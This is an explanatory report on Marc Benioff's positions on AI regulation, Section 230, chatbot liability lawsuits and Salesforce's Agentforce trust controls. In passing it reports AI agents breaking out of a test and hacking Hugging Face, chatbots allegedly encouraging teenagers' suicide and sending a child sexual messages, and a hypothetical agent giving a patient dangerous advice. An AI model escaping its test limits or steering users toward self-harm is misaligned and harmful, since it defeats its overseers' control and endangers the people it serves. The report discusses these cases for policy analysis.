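# Marc Benioff on AI regulation, trust and artificial general intelligence

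## Who Marc Benioff is and what he said about regulating technology before 2025

Marc Benioff is an American software executive. He co-founded Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells business software over the internet, and is its chairman and chief executive. He also owns the magazine TIME. Since 2018 he has called on governments to regulate parts of the technology industry, first social media and later artificial intelligence. He has repeatedly argued that companies should answer for the harm their products do, that AI will succeed only if people trust it, and that talk of machines with general, human-like intelligence went well beyond what AI could do at the time.

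Benioff started as a programmer and later moved into sales. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff about AI Abundance*, he recalls that at about fifteen he sold a program called How to Juggle for $75 to a magazine that mailed software to its readers on cassettes. He spent the summer of 1984 at Apple, helping to fix the tools that outside programmers used to write Macintosh software. In 1986 he joined the database company Oracle, where his first job was answering the toll-free phone line. He stayed thirteen years, much of it in sales and marketing, and left in 1999 to start Salesforce.

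Salesforce's core product is customer relationship management software, a shared record of who a firm's customers are, what they have bought, what they have complained about and which salesperson should call them next. Firms pay a subscription and use it through a web browser, which was unusual in 1999, when business software still came on discs. Customers include Disney, the clothing company Under Armour and US government agencies. In the Fortune podcast interview *Agentic AI is a ‘new labor model’* (2024), Benioff said Salesforce had 75,000 employees, $38 billion in revenue and 135,000 customers.

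Salesforce holds a large amount of other companies' customer data (about 230 petabytes in 2024, by Benioff's count), has sold AI features under the name Einstein since the mid-2010s, and made a promise about AI at the White House's request in 2023. Benioff is still not an obvious authority on AI policy, because Salesforce runs no social network and does not build the largest AI models. He has made most of his better-known remarks on regulation at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where heads of government and chief executives share panels.

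Benioff is open about using his public platform to sell. He told Stratechery that he tries out marketing messages on Twitter first, like a comedian testing jokes in a small club, and he stood by the advice in one of his books that an entrepreneur should pose either as the leader of an industry or as the leader's opponent. This doesn't make his views on regulation insincere, but a tweet from him about a rival technology company may also be marketing.

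### The terms

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. It works by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. This method lets it write fluently about almost anything, but it can also produce fluent falsehoods, which people in the field call hallucinations.

Consumer chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, let the general public talk to a language model. Benioff uses them himself. After he ruptured an Achilles tendon scuba diving in September 2024, he asked one how to help it heal, and he described the experience to Stratechery as "super search". Enterprise AI is AI that vendors sell to organisations for use on their own data and work. An enterprise system might answer questions about one insurer's policies for its staff or customers, under a contract reviewed by lawyers on both sides, whereas a consumer chatbot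 will talk to a fourteen-year-old about whatever is on their mind. Benioff's business is enterprise AI, and his harshest criticism has generally been of consumer products.

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Benioff's favourite example, which he gave to both Stratechery and Fortune, is a patient who goes home from hospital after a scan with instructions to drink water, finish the tablets and come back for a repeat blood test. The hospital has nobody to ring and check on the patient. An agent would text to ask about the tablets and the pain, then book the blood test for Tuesday at eight. Fortune's interviewer, Diane Brady, said it sounded "a little like a high-end chatbot". The agent differs from a chatbot in that it can book the test in the hospital's calendar as well as tell the patient it is due. Salesforce's own agent product,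 Agentforce, dates from 2024.

The last two terms are less precisely defined. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ enough that two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across many tasks.

### Section 230

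The law Benioff has attacked most often is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. If a user of a gardening forum falsely posts that the owner of a local nursery poisons her neighbours' dogs, the owner can sue the user for libel, but she cannot sue the forum for carrying the post. The statute forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A newspaper that printed the same lie on its letters page would have no such protection, and neither would the forum if its own staff had written the post.

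Congress wrote Section 230 to protect "good Samaritans" who cleaned up their sites, since a forum that deleted some posts might otherwise look like an editor who had approved the rest, as Angelo (2026) explains in *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector*. Courts have since applied the law to services that do much more than host posts. Angelo cites *Force v. Facebook*, a 2019 case in which the court held that Facebook was not liable for algorithms alleged to have connected members of Hamas with one another. A lot of the anger at Section 230 arises because a company whose software chooses which posts to promote to which people gets much the same protection as a forum that leaves a post up.

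### Cigarettes, then publishers

Benioff's first widely reported call for regulation, made before he turned to Section 230, came at Davos on 23 January 2018, when he told CNBC that the government should treat Facebook the way it had treated tobacco. According to Bach (2018), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Wants to Regulate Facebook Like Cigarettes*, he argued that cigarettes are addictive and bad for people, that technology also has addictive qualities, which product designers work to strengthen, and that "we need to rein that back". He also said, NBC Boston reported, that cigarettes have a minimum age and rules on promotion, while social media had neither. CBS News' *Salesforce CEO Benioff Compares Facebook To 'Big Tobacco'* reports that he said chief executives were not doing enough and politicians had to step in.

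By October 2019 Benioff had turned to a different area of law. On the 16th, while promoting his new book, *Trailblazer*, he spoke at a journalism awards dinner in New York. According to Next TV's *'Time' Owner Benioff*, he said the government should "absolutely" break up Facebook, and that Facebook should count as a publisher, as TIME does. He also called for an end to Section 230 because it gave "a lot of air cover to a lot of organizations" for propaganda on their platforms. He tweeted the demand the same day, and Techdirt (2019), a technology-policy blog, reproduced the tweet in full, including the line "We must have standards & practices decided by law." AI was already one of his concerns, but a minor one. The Wall Street Journal's *Marc Benioff of Salesforce Sounds Alarm on Technology* (2019) reported that he wanted much stronger controls on social media, artificial intelligence and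 other technologies.

Benioff made the tobacco argument and the publisher argument in the same tweet, but they lead to different laws. Tobacco rules regulate the product by setting an age limit and restricting advertising, and they apply whether or not any smoker sues. Publisher liability covers content and is enforced after the fact, one lawsuit at a time. Repealing Section 230 would do little about an addictive feed, which is Facebook's own design and not something a user posted. It would also do little about propaganda, because a plaintiff needs a legal wrong to sue over, such as libel, and most propaganda is lawful speech in the United States. The remedy Benioff named most often therefore fits neither of the two harms he named most often very well, and the tobacco model is the better match for his concerns.

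Daphne Keller, who then directed work on the liability of online intermediaries at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, had a more practical objection. She told BuzzFeed News, in *As Marc Benioff Calls For A Better World*, that "just crossing out 230" and leaving the rest to the courts would be catastrophic. She expected years of uncertainty, which would hurt small companies more than large ones because they cannot afford to litigate, and said Facebook might come out ahead. Benioff has a partial answer, since his tweet called for replacing Section 230 with standards set by law. But he did not say what the standards would be, and without them Keller's objection stands.

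### The Backpage lawsuits

BuzzFeed News also found that on the day Benioff called for Section 230 to be abolished, Salesforce's lawyers were relying on it in a court in Harris County, Texas. The plaintiffs were victims of sex trafficking whose traffickers had advertised them on Backpage, a classified-advertising site that had bought software from Salesforce. Their lead lawyer, Annie McAdams, said the company had claimed the same immunity in all seven such cases against it. Salesforce did not respond to BuzzFeed's questions. The article also reported that a Salesforce blog post a month earlier had encouraged customers to spend money on Facebook's services, and that the company had invited the cigarette maker Philip Morris International to present at Dreamforce, its annual conference.

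This proves little as an argument about Section 230, because a person can think a law is bad and still use it while it is in force, and a company's lawyers will raise whatever defence is available. But the cases went on for years and came to test what accountability means for a firm like Salesforce, which had published nothing and only supplied tools to a business that did.

A federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled in 2023 that Section 230 did not protect Salesforce's services to Backpage. In *A.B. v. Salesforce Inc* (Morales, 2024), a panel of another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reached the same result on 19 December 2024. The victims' claims did not treat Salesforce as the publisher or speaker of anyone's advertisements, so Section 230, which concerns publishers and speakers, did not protect it. The panel ruled only on immunity and did not decide whether Salesforce had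 done anything wrong, so the victims could go on trying to prove their claims.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, argues in *The Fifth Circuit's Campaign to Undermine Section 230 Is Making Progress* (2024) that the decision is a serious mistake. He worries that if victims can sue a site's software vendors but not the site itself, vendors will turn away lawful customers because they cannot estimate the risk. This worry is fair, and it applies to Salesforce's whole business. The counter-argument is that a vendor that knows what its customer is doing and helps it grow has made its own choice. Benioff's demand that technology companies answer for the damage they do is not obviously limited to social media companies.

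### AI and the "Hiroshima moment"

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Benioff was talking about AI in the terms he had used for social media. He also warned that summer that "nobody wants a Hiroshima moment to understand how dangerous AI is" (Associated Press, 2023). MediaPost's *Marc Benioff Says Users And Governments Must Work Together To Control AI* quotes a mild proposal from the same interview. He asked for "a multi-stakeholder approach", in which companies, governments and non-governmental organisations would draw up guidelines together.

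He also said in that interview that technologies are "never good or bad" and that what matters is what people do with them. This common view is hard to reconcile with his cigarette comparison, because cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, which is why governments regulate cigarettes and not just smokers' behaviour. If AI is a neutral tool, responsibility falls mainly on whoever misuses it, but if it is more like tobacco, responsibility falls first on the maker. Benioff has used both comparisons and did not, at least in these years, choose between them.

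Salesforce took a more formal step on 12 September 2023, when it signed a set of voluntary commitments on AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists it with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability. Seven larger AI developers had made similar promises in July. The new signers promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) and to let outsiders report security flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Finally, they pledged to research bias and privacy and to work on problems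 such as cancer and climate change.

The promises were voluntary, and the announcement set no penalty for breaking them. The administration called them a "bridge to government action", and Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) mentioned them alongside a draft executive order and several bills in Congress. A year later, the company assessed its own progress in Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024). It counted 19 internal and two external exercises in which testers attacked its AI models to find weaknesses, and credited the testing with a 35% cut in toxic, biased or unsafe output from one marketing feature. Other entries give weaker evidence. Under the promise to help users recognise AI-generated images, the summary describes more than 350 internal ethics reviews but mentions no watermark or label. Under the promise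 to report on its systems publicly, it points to fact sheets for some of its predictive models, which do not generate text. Self-assessments tend to have gaps like these, which is one reason to want a regulator.

Benioff repeated the Hiroshima line at Davos on 18 January 2024, on a panel about AI. CNBC's *Davos 2024* (2024) quotes him as saying that the technology had taken "a huge leap forward" and warning: "We don't want to see an AI Hiroshima." He cited safety summits and the industry's talk of trust as signs that people were taking the danger seriously. He also described less severe dangers. Business Insider's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI can't be 'bad' like social media* (2024) reports that he complained about hallucinations ("we're talking to them, and then they lie") and argued that AI needs regulation if the public is to trust it. He called social media a "shit show" and did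 not want the same for AI. "We want a good healthy relationship with these regulators," he added, according to a Washington Post report that IOL carried.

Benioff has repeatedly used social media as his example when discussing the regulation of technology. In 2018 he described it as an addictive product that nobody had regulated, in 2019 as a publisher that nobody could sue, and by 2024 as an example of what happens to an industry when governments regulate it late. He used the example again in January 2026, when he returned to Davos to talk about AI and children. It is a reasonable lesson to draw from the history of social media, and many legislators have drawn it too.

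Benioff's proposals for regulation changed more than the lesson behind them. For Facebook, whose business he was not in, he wanted tobacco-style rules, the repeal of a named statute and a break-up. For AI, which he sells, he wanted guidelines, summits and good relations with regulators, and he named no law to pass or agency to create. Either self-interest or timing could explain the difference, since critics in 2018 could point to more than a decade of damage from Facebook, while ChatGPT was only fourteen months old in early 2024. His December 2024 interview with Fortune, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election, does not show which explanation is right. Benioff said that presidents change, that Salesforce's values do not, and that the US government would be a customer either way. A few minutes later, Brady remarked that less regulation at a time of innovation was "not necessarily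 a bad thing" and then asked about San Francisco. Benioff answered the question about San Francisco without addressing the remark about regulation.

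## Accountability: who should answer when a chatbot harms someone

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Benioff spoke about AI more harshly than he had been, telling Sara Eisen of CNBC that AI models had become "suicide coaches" over the past year. Briefly's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff calls out AI models as 'suicide coaches'* reports that he was referring to a *60 Minutes* segment on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters, and that he said its AI "was coaching children into suicide". He added that growth could not come at any cost and that "there has to be some regulation".

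On a panel about economic growth the same day, Benioff asked what was more important, "growth or our kids?" Angelo notes that the other speakers included Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google had agreed that month to settle lawsuits over Character.AI. Benioff aimed most of his criticism at Section 230. Quartz (2026) quotes him complaining that technology companies hate every regulation "except for one". If a language model coaches a child into suicide, he said, its maker is "not responsible because of Section 230". In other remarks that month, reposted by 1001rss, he called holding people accountable "step one" and said that revising the law would save lives.

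In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, launched the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva, with Benioff and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, as co-chairs. Under the commission's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, members will consider how societies should respond to "negative outcomes" from AI, and will draw on what governments learned from managing social media, Benioff's usual example. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists 44 founding members, including Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. At their first meeting, commissioners called for urgent action on trust and access, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The commission can recommend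 policies but cannot make any company liable.

Benioff's case for liability has three premises: that chatbots have contributed to deaths, that Section 230 lets the companies behind them escape responsibility, and that liability would make those companies behave differently.

### What the death cases establish

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. Futurism reports that the lawsuit alleges the chatbots abused him sexually and emotionally, and that this led to his obsessive use of the app and finally to his death. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that, according to the complaint, he killed himself moments after telling a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he would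 "come home right now".

Garcia (2025) documented some of this in her Senate testimony, attaching examples of the sexually explicit messages her son had received and saying that an adult who sent them to a child would be in prison. The claim that the chatbots caused his death remains an allegation. Character.AI and Google denied wrongdoing and then, in early January 2026, agreed to settle with several families whose teenagers had died or hurt themselves. Settling is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it means that no jury will hear the evidence on cause.

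The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Matt and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, after what their lawyer called "months of encouragement from ChatGPT". In June 2026 a Canadian mother brought a similar claim over her daughter. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes her claim as part of mounting litigation.

Enterprise AI World's *Calls for AI Regulation are Heard at the World Economic Forum* gives two numbers that people often cite alongside these cases. A database counts at least 12 deaths between March 2023 and November 2025 in which chatbot conversations played a role. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's number counts users in distress, not how many of them the product made worse or better,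 and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Still, there is little room for error, because if ChatGPT handled 99.9% of those people well, it would fail about a thousand of them every week.

It is reasonable to believe that chatbots made things worse for some people who died, and the Setzer messages alone are bad enough to justify asking who should answer for them. Calling chatbots "suicide coaches" is a much stronger claim because it implies that they talked people into suicide. No court has found that in any of these cases.

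### Whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for content that someone else supplied. When a chatbot answers a teenager, the company's own software composes the answer, so the company is roughly in the position of a forum whose staff wrote the post. The question is harder when a chatbot repeats somebody's web page nearly word for word, or when a user wrote the character's description, as with many Character.AI characters. Angelo suggests that the law could shield companies from liability for deepfakes, which is more plausible because a user asks for the image and then posts it.

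Character.AI moved to dismiss Garcia's suit mostly on the ground that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, and compared its characters to the ones players talk to in video games, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead, including wrongful death. The product-liability claims survived only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling came from one trial court and decided only whether the case could continue, and the case settled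 before an appeals court could review it.

Later cases suggest the same thing. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that plaintiffs and courts mostly relied on ordinary product liability, negligence and defamation law in chatbot cases, without reaching Section 230. It discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case over false statements by ChatGPT. OpenAI won because it had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, so the court found no negligence. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

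Another ruling, *Bouck*, goes further by letting claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform becomes a "creator" of unlawful advertising when its own generative AI tool helps make the advertisement. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision does not bind other courts and that the appeals court may never endorse it. Section 230 still gives platforms strong protection when third parties supply the content. In September 2026, Google used it to defeat a suit over cryptocurrency-scam apps in its app store, as Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports.

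Benioff was therefore wrong, or at least premature, to say at Davos that Section 230 shields chatbot makers from liability. None of these rulings gave an AI developer immunity for its chatbot's own words. Repealing the law would greatly affect social media companies but do little to help a family like the Setzers.

The real obstacles for such families are other legal defences. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is also relying on the First Amendment, which Congress cannot repeal by statute. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a serious argument for that defence, which is that if chatbot output had no protection,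 a government could dictate what chatbots say about gender or marriage. Conway's ruling left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

### Lawsuits and "before people are hurt"

Benioff returned to accountability in an interview in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, during Dreamforce. Herrera (2026) reports in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* that he dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity but said companies must answer for their products "before people are hurt". He said this means anticipating possible harm and ranking their values, so that they know which comes first when two conflict. He also proposed a list, like the Fortune 500, that would rank companies by their ethics. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies, but he pointed to product liability as a legal mechanism, under which a carmaker pays if a car malfunctions.

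Product liability pays people only after they are hurt. Garcia could sue only because her son had died. The usual reply is that liability also prevents harm, because companies can foresee lawsuits and fixing a defect costs less than paying for the injuries it causes. There is some evidence of this with chatbots. AI companies announced new safety features after the criticism and lawsuits, though Enterprise AI World adds that critics find them inadequate. But those features also came after the deaths, so any deterrent effect could protect only later users.

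Liability deters best when the injured person can find out what went wrong and the company can afford to pay. Car crashes mostly meet both conditions. A chatbot's influence on a depressed teenager is much harder to prove, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Cars are also an odd example because carmakers face regulation as well as lawsuits. They must meet federal safety standards, and their customers need licences. Scott Anthony, a professor at Dartmouth's business school, made a similar point to Fortune in December 2025. He noted that speed limits and driving licences came some time after the car, and said a hands-off approach to AI was "really bad".

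Benioff told Herrera that "only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab" and concluded that they "must hold themselves responsible for their safety". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) (2026) and others including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media drew a different conclusion in a letter to the Senate dated 16 September, the day Fortune published the interview. They wrote that the government should set binding standards and require independent audits because neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what these models can do. Their conclusion follows better, because outsiders who cannot see inside a laboratory cannot tell whether it is holding itself responsible.

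### Pace and new laws at Dreamforce

The other chief executives on stage that week disagreed in public about how fast to develop AI. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had then disclosed similar incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the hack a terrifying wake-up call and said companies should pace their work so that safety stays ahead of capability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay on 12 September arguing for a slower pace. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Amodei asked at Dreamforce what the industry could do "to set standards for everyone". He compared the situation to a rival carmaker having a brake problem, and said that even a company with the best record should check its own brakes.

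Huang took the opposite view, telling the audience, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He said that a company unsure whether its product is safe should not release it. Benioff, who interviewed both men, later said that the laboratories can set their own pace and must be accountable. When ABC7 San Francisco asked him about Huang's remark on new laws, he said it was "a very fluid moment" and that "we already have regulations around the models" (*AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce*, 2026).

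Altman agreed with Amodei on pace but was closer to Huang on law. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) groups Altman, Huang and Benioff together as preferring self-regulation to legal constraint, and describes Amodei as slightly open to legal constraint.

The proposals from Huang and Benioff leave a gap for harm that happens before a product is released. Huang's rule first applies when a company decides whether to release a product, and product liability mainly covers products already on the market. The July hack happened during testing. Hugging Face had not bought a faulty agent from OpenAI, so to recover anything it would probably have to sue for negligence or under hacking law.

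In January Benioff said there had to be some AI regulation, but by September he would not say whether there should be any. His position on liability had hardly changed, because the one concrete change he asked for in January was to Section 230, which decides when people can sue. Product liability, which he pointed to in September, is a better tool for holding companies liable because judges are already applying it to chatbots. By pointing to it, he also quietly dropped his claim that the law cannot reach AI companies. The topic had meanwhile changed from children and chatbots to agents that break into other companies' systems, and a person could sensibly want different rules for each. But lawsuits handle the newer danger worse, so it is strange that his support for regulation weakened as the conversation turned to it. Salesforce's investments in some of the companies concerned may be part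 of the explanation.

### When a business's own agent gives the bad advice

Benioff's favourite example is a hospital whose AI agent texts patients after they go home. Suppose the agent runs on Agentforce, and a patient replies that her calf is swollen and sore. The agent tells her to rest it and says the swelling should pass. She has a blood clot, which reaches her lungs and nearly kills her. In a similar real case, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Unlike the pastor, who had one obvious company to sue, the hospital's patient has at least three.

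The language model may come from an outside developer such as Anthropic, or it may be partly Salesforce's own. At Dreamforce the company launched Koa, a model for use inside Agentforce. Salesforce built Koa on Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Albertson's *AI progress and responsibility* (2026). Salesforce supplies the software that turns the model into an agent. The hospital writes the instructions, connects the patient records and decides which messages go to a nurse.

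Who is at fault depends on what went wrong. If the hospital loaded an out-of-date leaflet with the advice to rest a swollen leg, the fault is mostly the hospital's. If the leaflet was right and the hospital had instructed the agent to refer any report of swelling to a nurse, but the model made up an answer, the patient has a claim against whoever built the model and perhaps against Salesforce for selling it for this purpose. If Agentforce gave the hospital no reliable way to force a handover to a nurse, that looks like a design defect in Salesforce's product. The patient would need logs held by the companies to find out which of these happened.

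Benioff's car comparison suggests that Salesforce should answer for the harm in the hospital's case, a conclusion he may not like. A carmaker buys parts from suppliers, sells the finished car under its own name and answers to the injured driver even when a supplier made the faulty part. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier. Salesforce is in the carmaker's position because it assembles the agent and sells it under its own name. It could reply that software is a service, or that the hospital did the final assembly, and courts have not settled either point. It might also invoke Section 230 by arguing that another company's model supplied the words, though *Bouck* suggests that providing the tool could be enough to make Salesforce a creator of them. The disclaimers that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would be of little use here, because a hospital can hardly tell patients not to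 believe the texts it sends about their symptoms.

A company that supplies the chatbot's maker may be liable too. Conway refused to rule out Google's liability for aiding Character.AI. Tech Justice Law, which represented the family, attributes this to allegations that Google gave significant help and knew of the danger. Knowledge and help were also at issue in the Backpage lawsuits against Salesforce. With AI agents, other areas of law also face the question of who acted. In August 2026, Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt about an appeals court ruling that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. He pointed out that the hard part is working out which person.

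New state laws would not help this patient much. New York requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis lines and remind them that they are not talking to a human. California also has a companion-chatbot law, but a hospital's follow-up service is not a companion. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models too, but according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, not how to divide liability for a patient's injury. Her claim would rest on ordinary state law about negligence, medical malpractice and defective products.

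Congress could change that. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), override state AI laws. If the override extended to ordinary state injury law, the patient could end up worse off. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws alone. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards.

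The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to the hospital case. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the Hugging Face hack well, but it fits the patient's case less well, because she was using the agent when it misled her and because "developer" most naturally means the company that trained the model. If Salesforce had only built the agent around someone else's model, it could say that its supplier was liable, but that would be harder to argue with Koa.

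## Trust: what Benioff means by it and how well Agentforce meets it

The hospital's patient would have been better off if the agent had never given her the bad advice. Benioff uses the word "trust" for what makes an agent fit to rely on, and Salesforce's *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* calls trust the company's "#1 value." Salesforce mostly uses the word for properties of software that a customer's IT department could check.

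Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, quotes a definition of trust from Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI: customers should be able to trust the data an agent has, trust it to carry out processes consistently, and trust that they can see and control what it does. Together with the privacy promises in Salesforce's documentation, this gives four requirements: customer data must stay private, answers must rest on the business's own records, the agent must do only what the business permits, and a person must be able to take over.

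Benioff's "trust" differs from what AI researchers call alignment, which concerns what the underlying model is disposed to do. A model that would give anyone's phone number to a stranger is badly aligned for customer service, but a shop can still use it if the agent has no way to look up phone numbers. A well-aligned model will still give wrong answers if it has last year's returns policy. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, complained in 2025 that public discussion of AI had been mostly about models, according to Computer Weekly's *Salesforce execs at TDX 25*. Her colleagues presented Agentforce as a "whole system" in which the model matters less than the data and applications around it.

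Alignment still matters inside such a system. If a shop lets its agent refund up to $200, the model decides who deserves a refund, and it could give $200 to everyone who complains. Restrictions also fail if the agent can get around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### One refund request

Suppose a woman tells an online shoe shop that the boots she bought three weeks ago have split and asks for her $140 back. The shop's agent runs on Agentforce and uses a language model from an outside developer.

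Her message first goes to a router, which chooses the part of the agent that handles returns. The shop sets this up in Agent Script, Salesforce's language for specifying agents. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each part has its own instructions and list of actions, and that the model receives only the actions for the part in use. The returns part might be able to look up orders and issue refunds but not change prices.

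Salesforce's trust layer, also called the Einstein Trust Layer, sits between the shop's data and the model. It finds the woman's order and the returns policy and adds them to the prompt, the text sent to the model. Salesforce calls this grounding. Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* says that retrieval follows the access permissions the shop has already set, and warns customers to keep their data current.

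The next step Salesforce describes is masking, in which software replaces names, addresses and card details with placeholders before the prompt leaves Salesforce, then restores the real values when the answer returns. But Salesforce's worked example is a tool that suggests replies to a human service worker. Salesforce notes that masking is "currently disabled" for agents, so if the prompt about the boots includes the woman's name and address, the outside developer's model receives them unmasked.

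Her privacy then depends on a contract. Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* explains that outside developers agree to "zero data retention", meaning they keep neither the prompt nor the answer. OpenAI would normally keep both for a while to watch for abuse, so Salesforce now does that monitoring instead. The agreement gives her more protection than most people get from a consumer chatbot, but the shop has to trust the developer to honor it.

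The model now reads the order and the policy and requests a $140 refund. A fixed rule can check the date and the amount before any money moves. The model also writes a reply to the woman. The trust layer scores this reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which covers violence, sexual content, profanity, hate and physical harm, but not whether the reply is true. A polite message confirming a refund that the shop never issued would therefore score close to zero.

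Salesforce records the prompt, the original answer and the toxicity scores in a time-stamped audit trail, the kind of log the injured patient would need.

If the boots were forty days old, the shop might want a person to decide. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that staff and agents in Salesforce's own support operation work together under what Benioff calls an omnichannel supervisor. But someone has to write the rule that sends old boots to a person, or the model has to identify the case as unusual on its own.

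Salesforce is more cautious in its instructions to developers than in its marketing. Its *Trust Layer* guide recommends that, "for the majority of use cases", a person check each answer before it reaches the public, and it tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for what they send. An agent that answers shoppers by itself skips that check, which is much of the reason it saves money. The guide is also hard to reconcile with Benioff's comparison to carmakers, because carmakers cannot make drivers ultimately responsible for the brakes.

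In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Agentforce's protections that could have let outsiders obtain customer data. The flaw has since been fixed.

### Why Salesforce added fixed rules

In late 2025 Salesforce executives began telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models, The Information reported. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She blamed the models' randomness and their frequent failure to follow instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when a user asked about something else.

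This matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's errors can add up over many steps. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors. It will get all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). If ordinary code handles eight of the steps without error and the model handles two, the success rate rises to about 96%. Code can compare a purchase date with a thirty-day limit and get the same answer every time, so there is little reason to ask a language model to do it.

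Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) makes the same case, arguing that businesses "cannot hallucinate a financial transaction" and need to know that an agent will behave correctly "every single time". Salesforce argues that the model should work out what the customer wants and that fixed logic should carry out the critical actions. Thattai told Morgan that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Earlier in 2025, Benioff had put the accuracy of Salesforce's agents at about 93%.

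Thattai denied that Salesforce had lost faith in language models and said the company had believed from the start that a model alone was not enough. He is probably right that the models had not got worse. Customers had moved from demonstrations to real work, where a mistake costs someone money. Parulekar's remark is still an admission that Salesforce had expected more of the models than they delivered.

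Fixed rules help only if the model classifies the request correctly. If it treats the split boots as a question about sizing, the refund rule never runs. A shop that writes a rule for every situation will end up with something like an old telephone menu, which is the kind of software that agents are supposed to replace.

### How reliable the agents are in tests

Some of the best evidence against trusting these agents too much comes from Salesforce's own researchers. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) built two simulated companies inside Salesforce's software, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, and filled them with about 84,000 invented records. They wrote 4,280 queries for nine models to answer using tools for searching the records. Most queries covered 19 kinds of office task, such as sending a support case to the right team or spotting an invalid combination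 of products on a price quote. The rest asked for confidential information.

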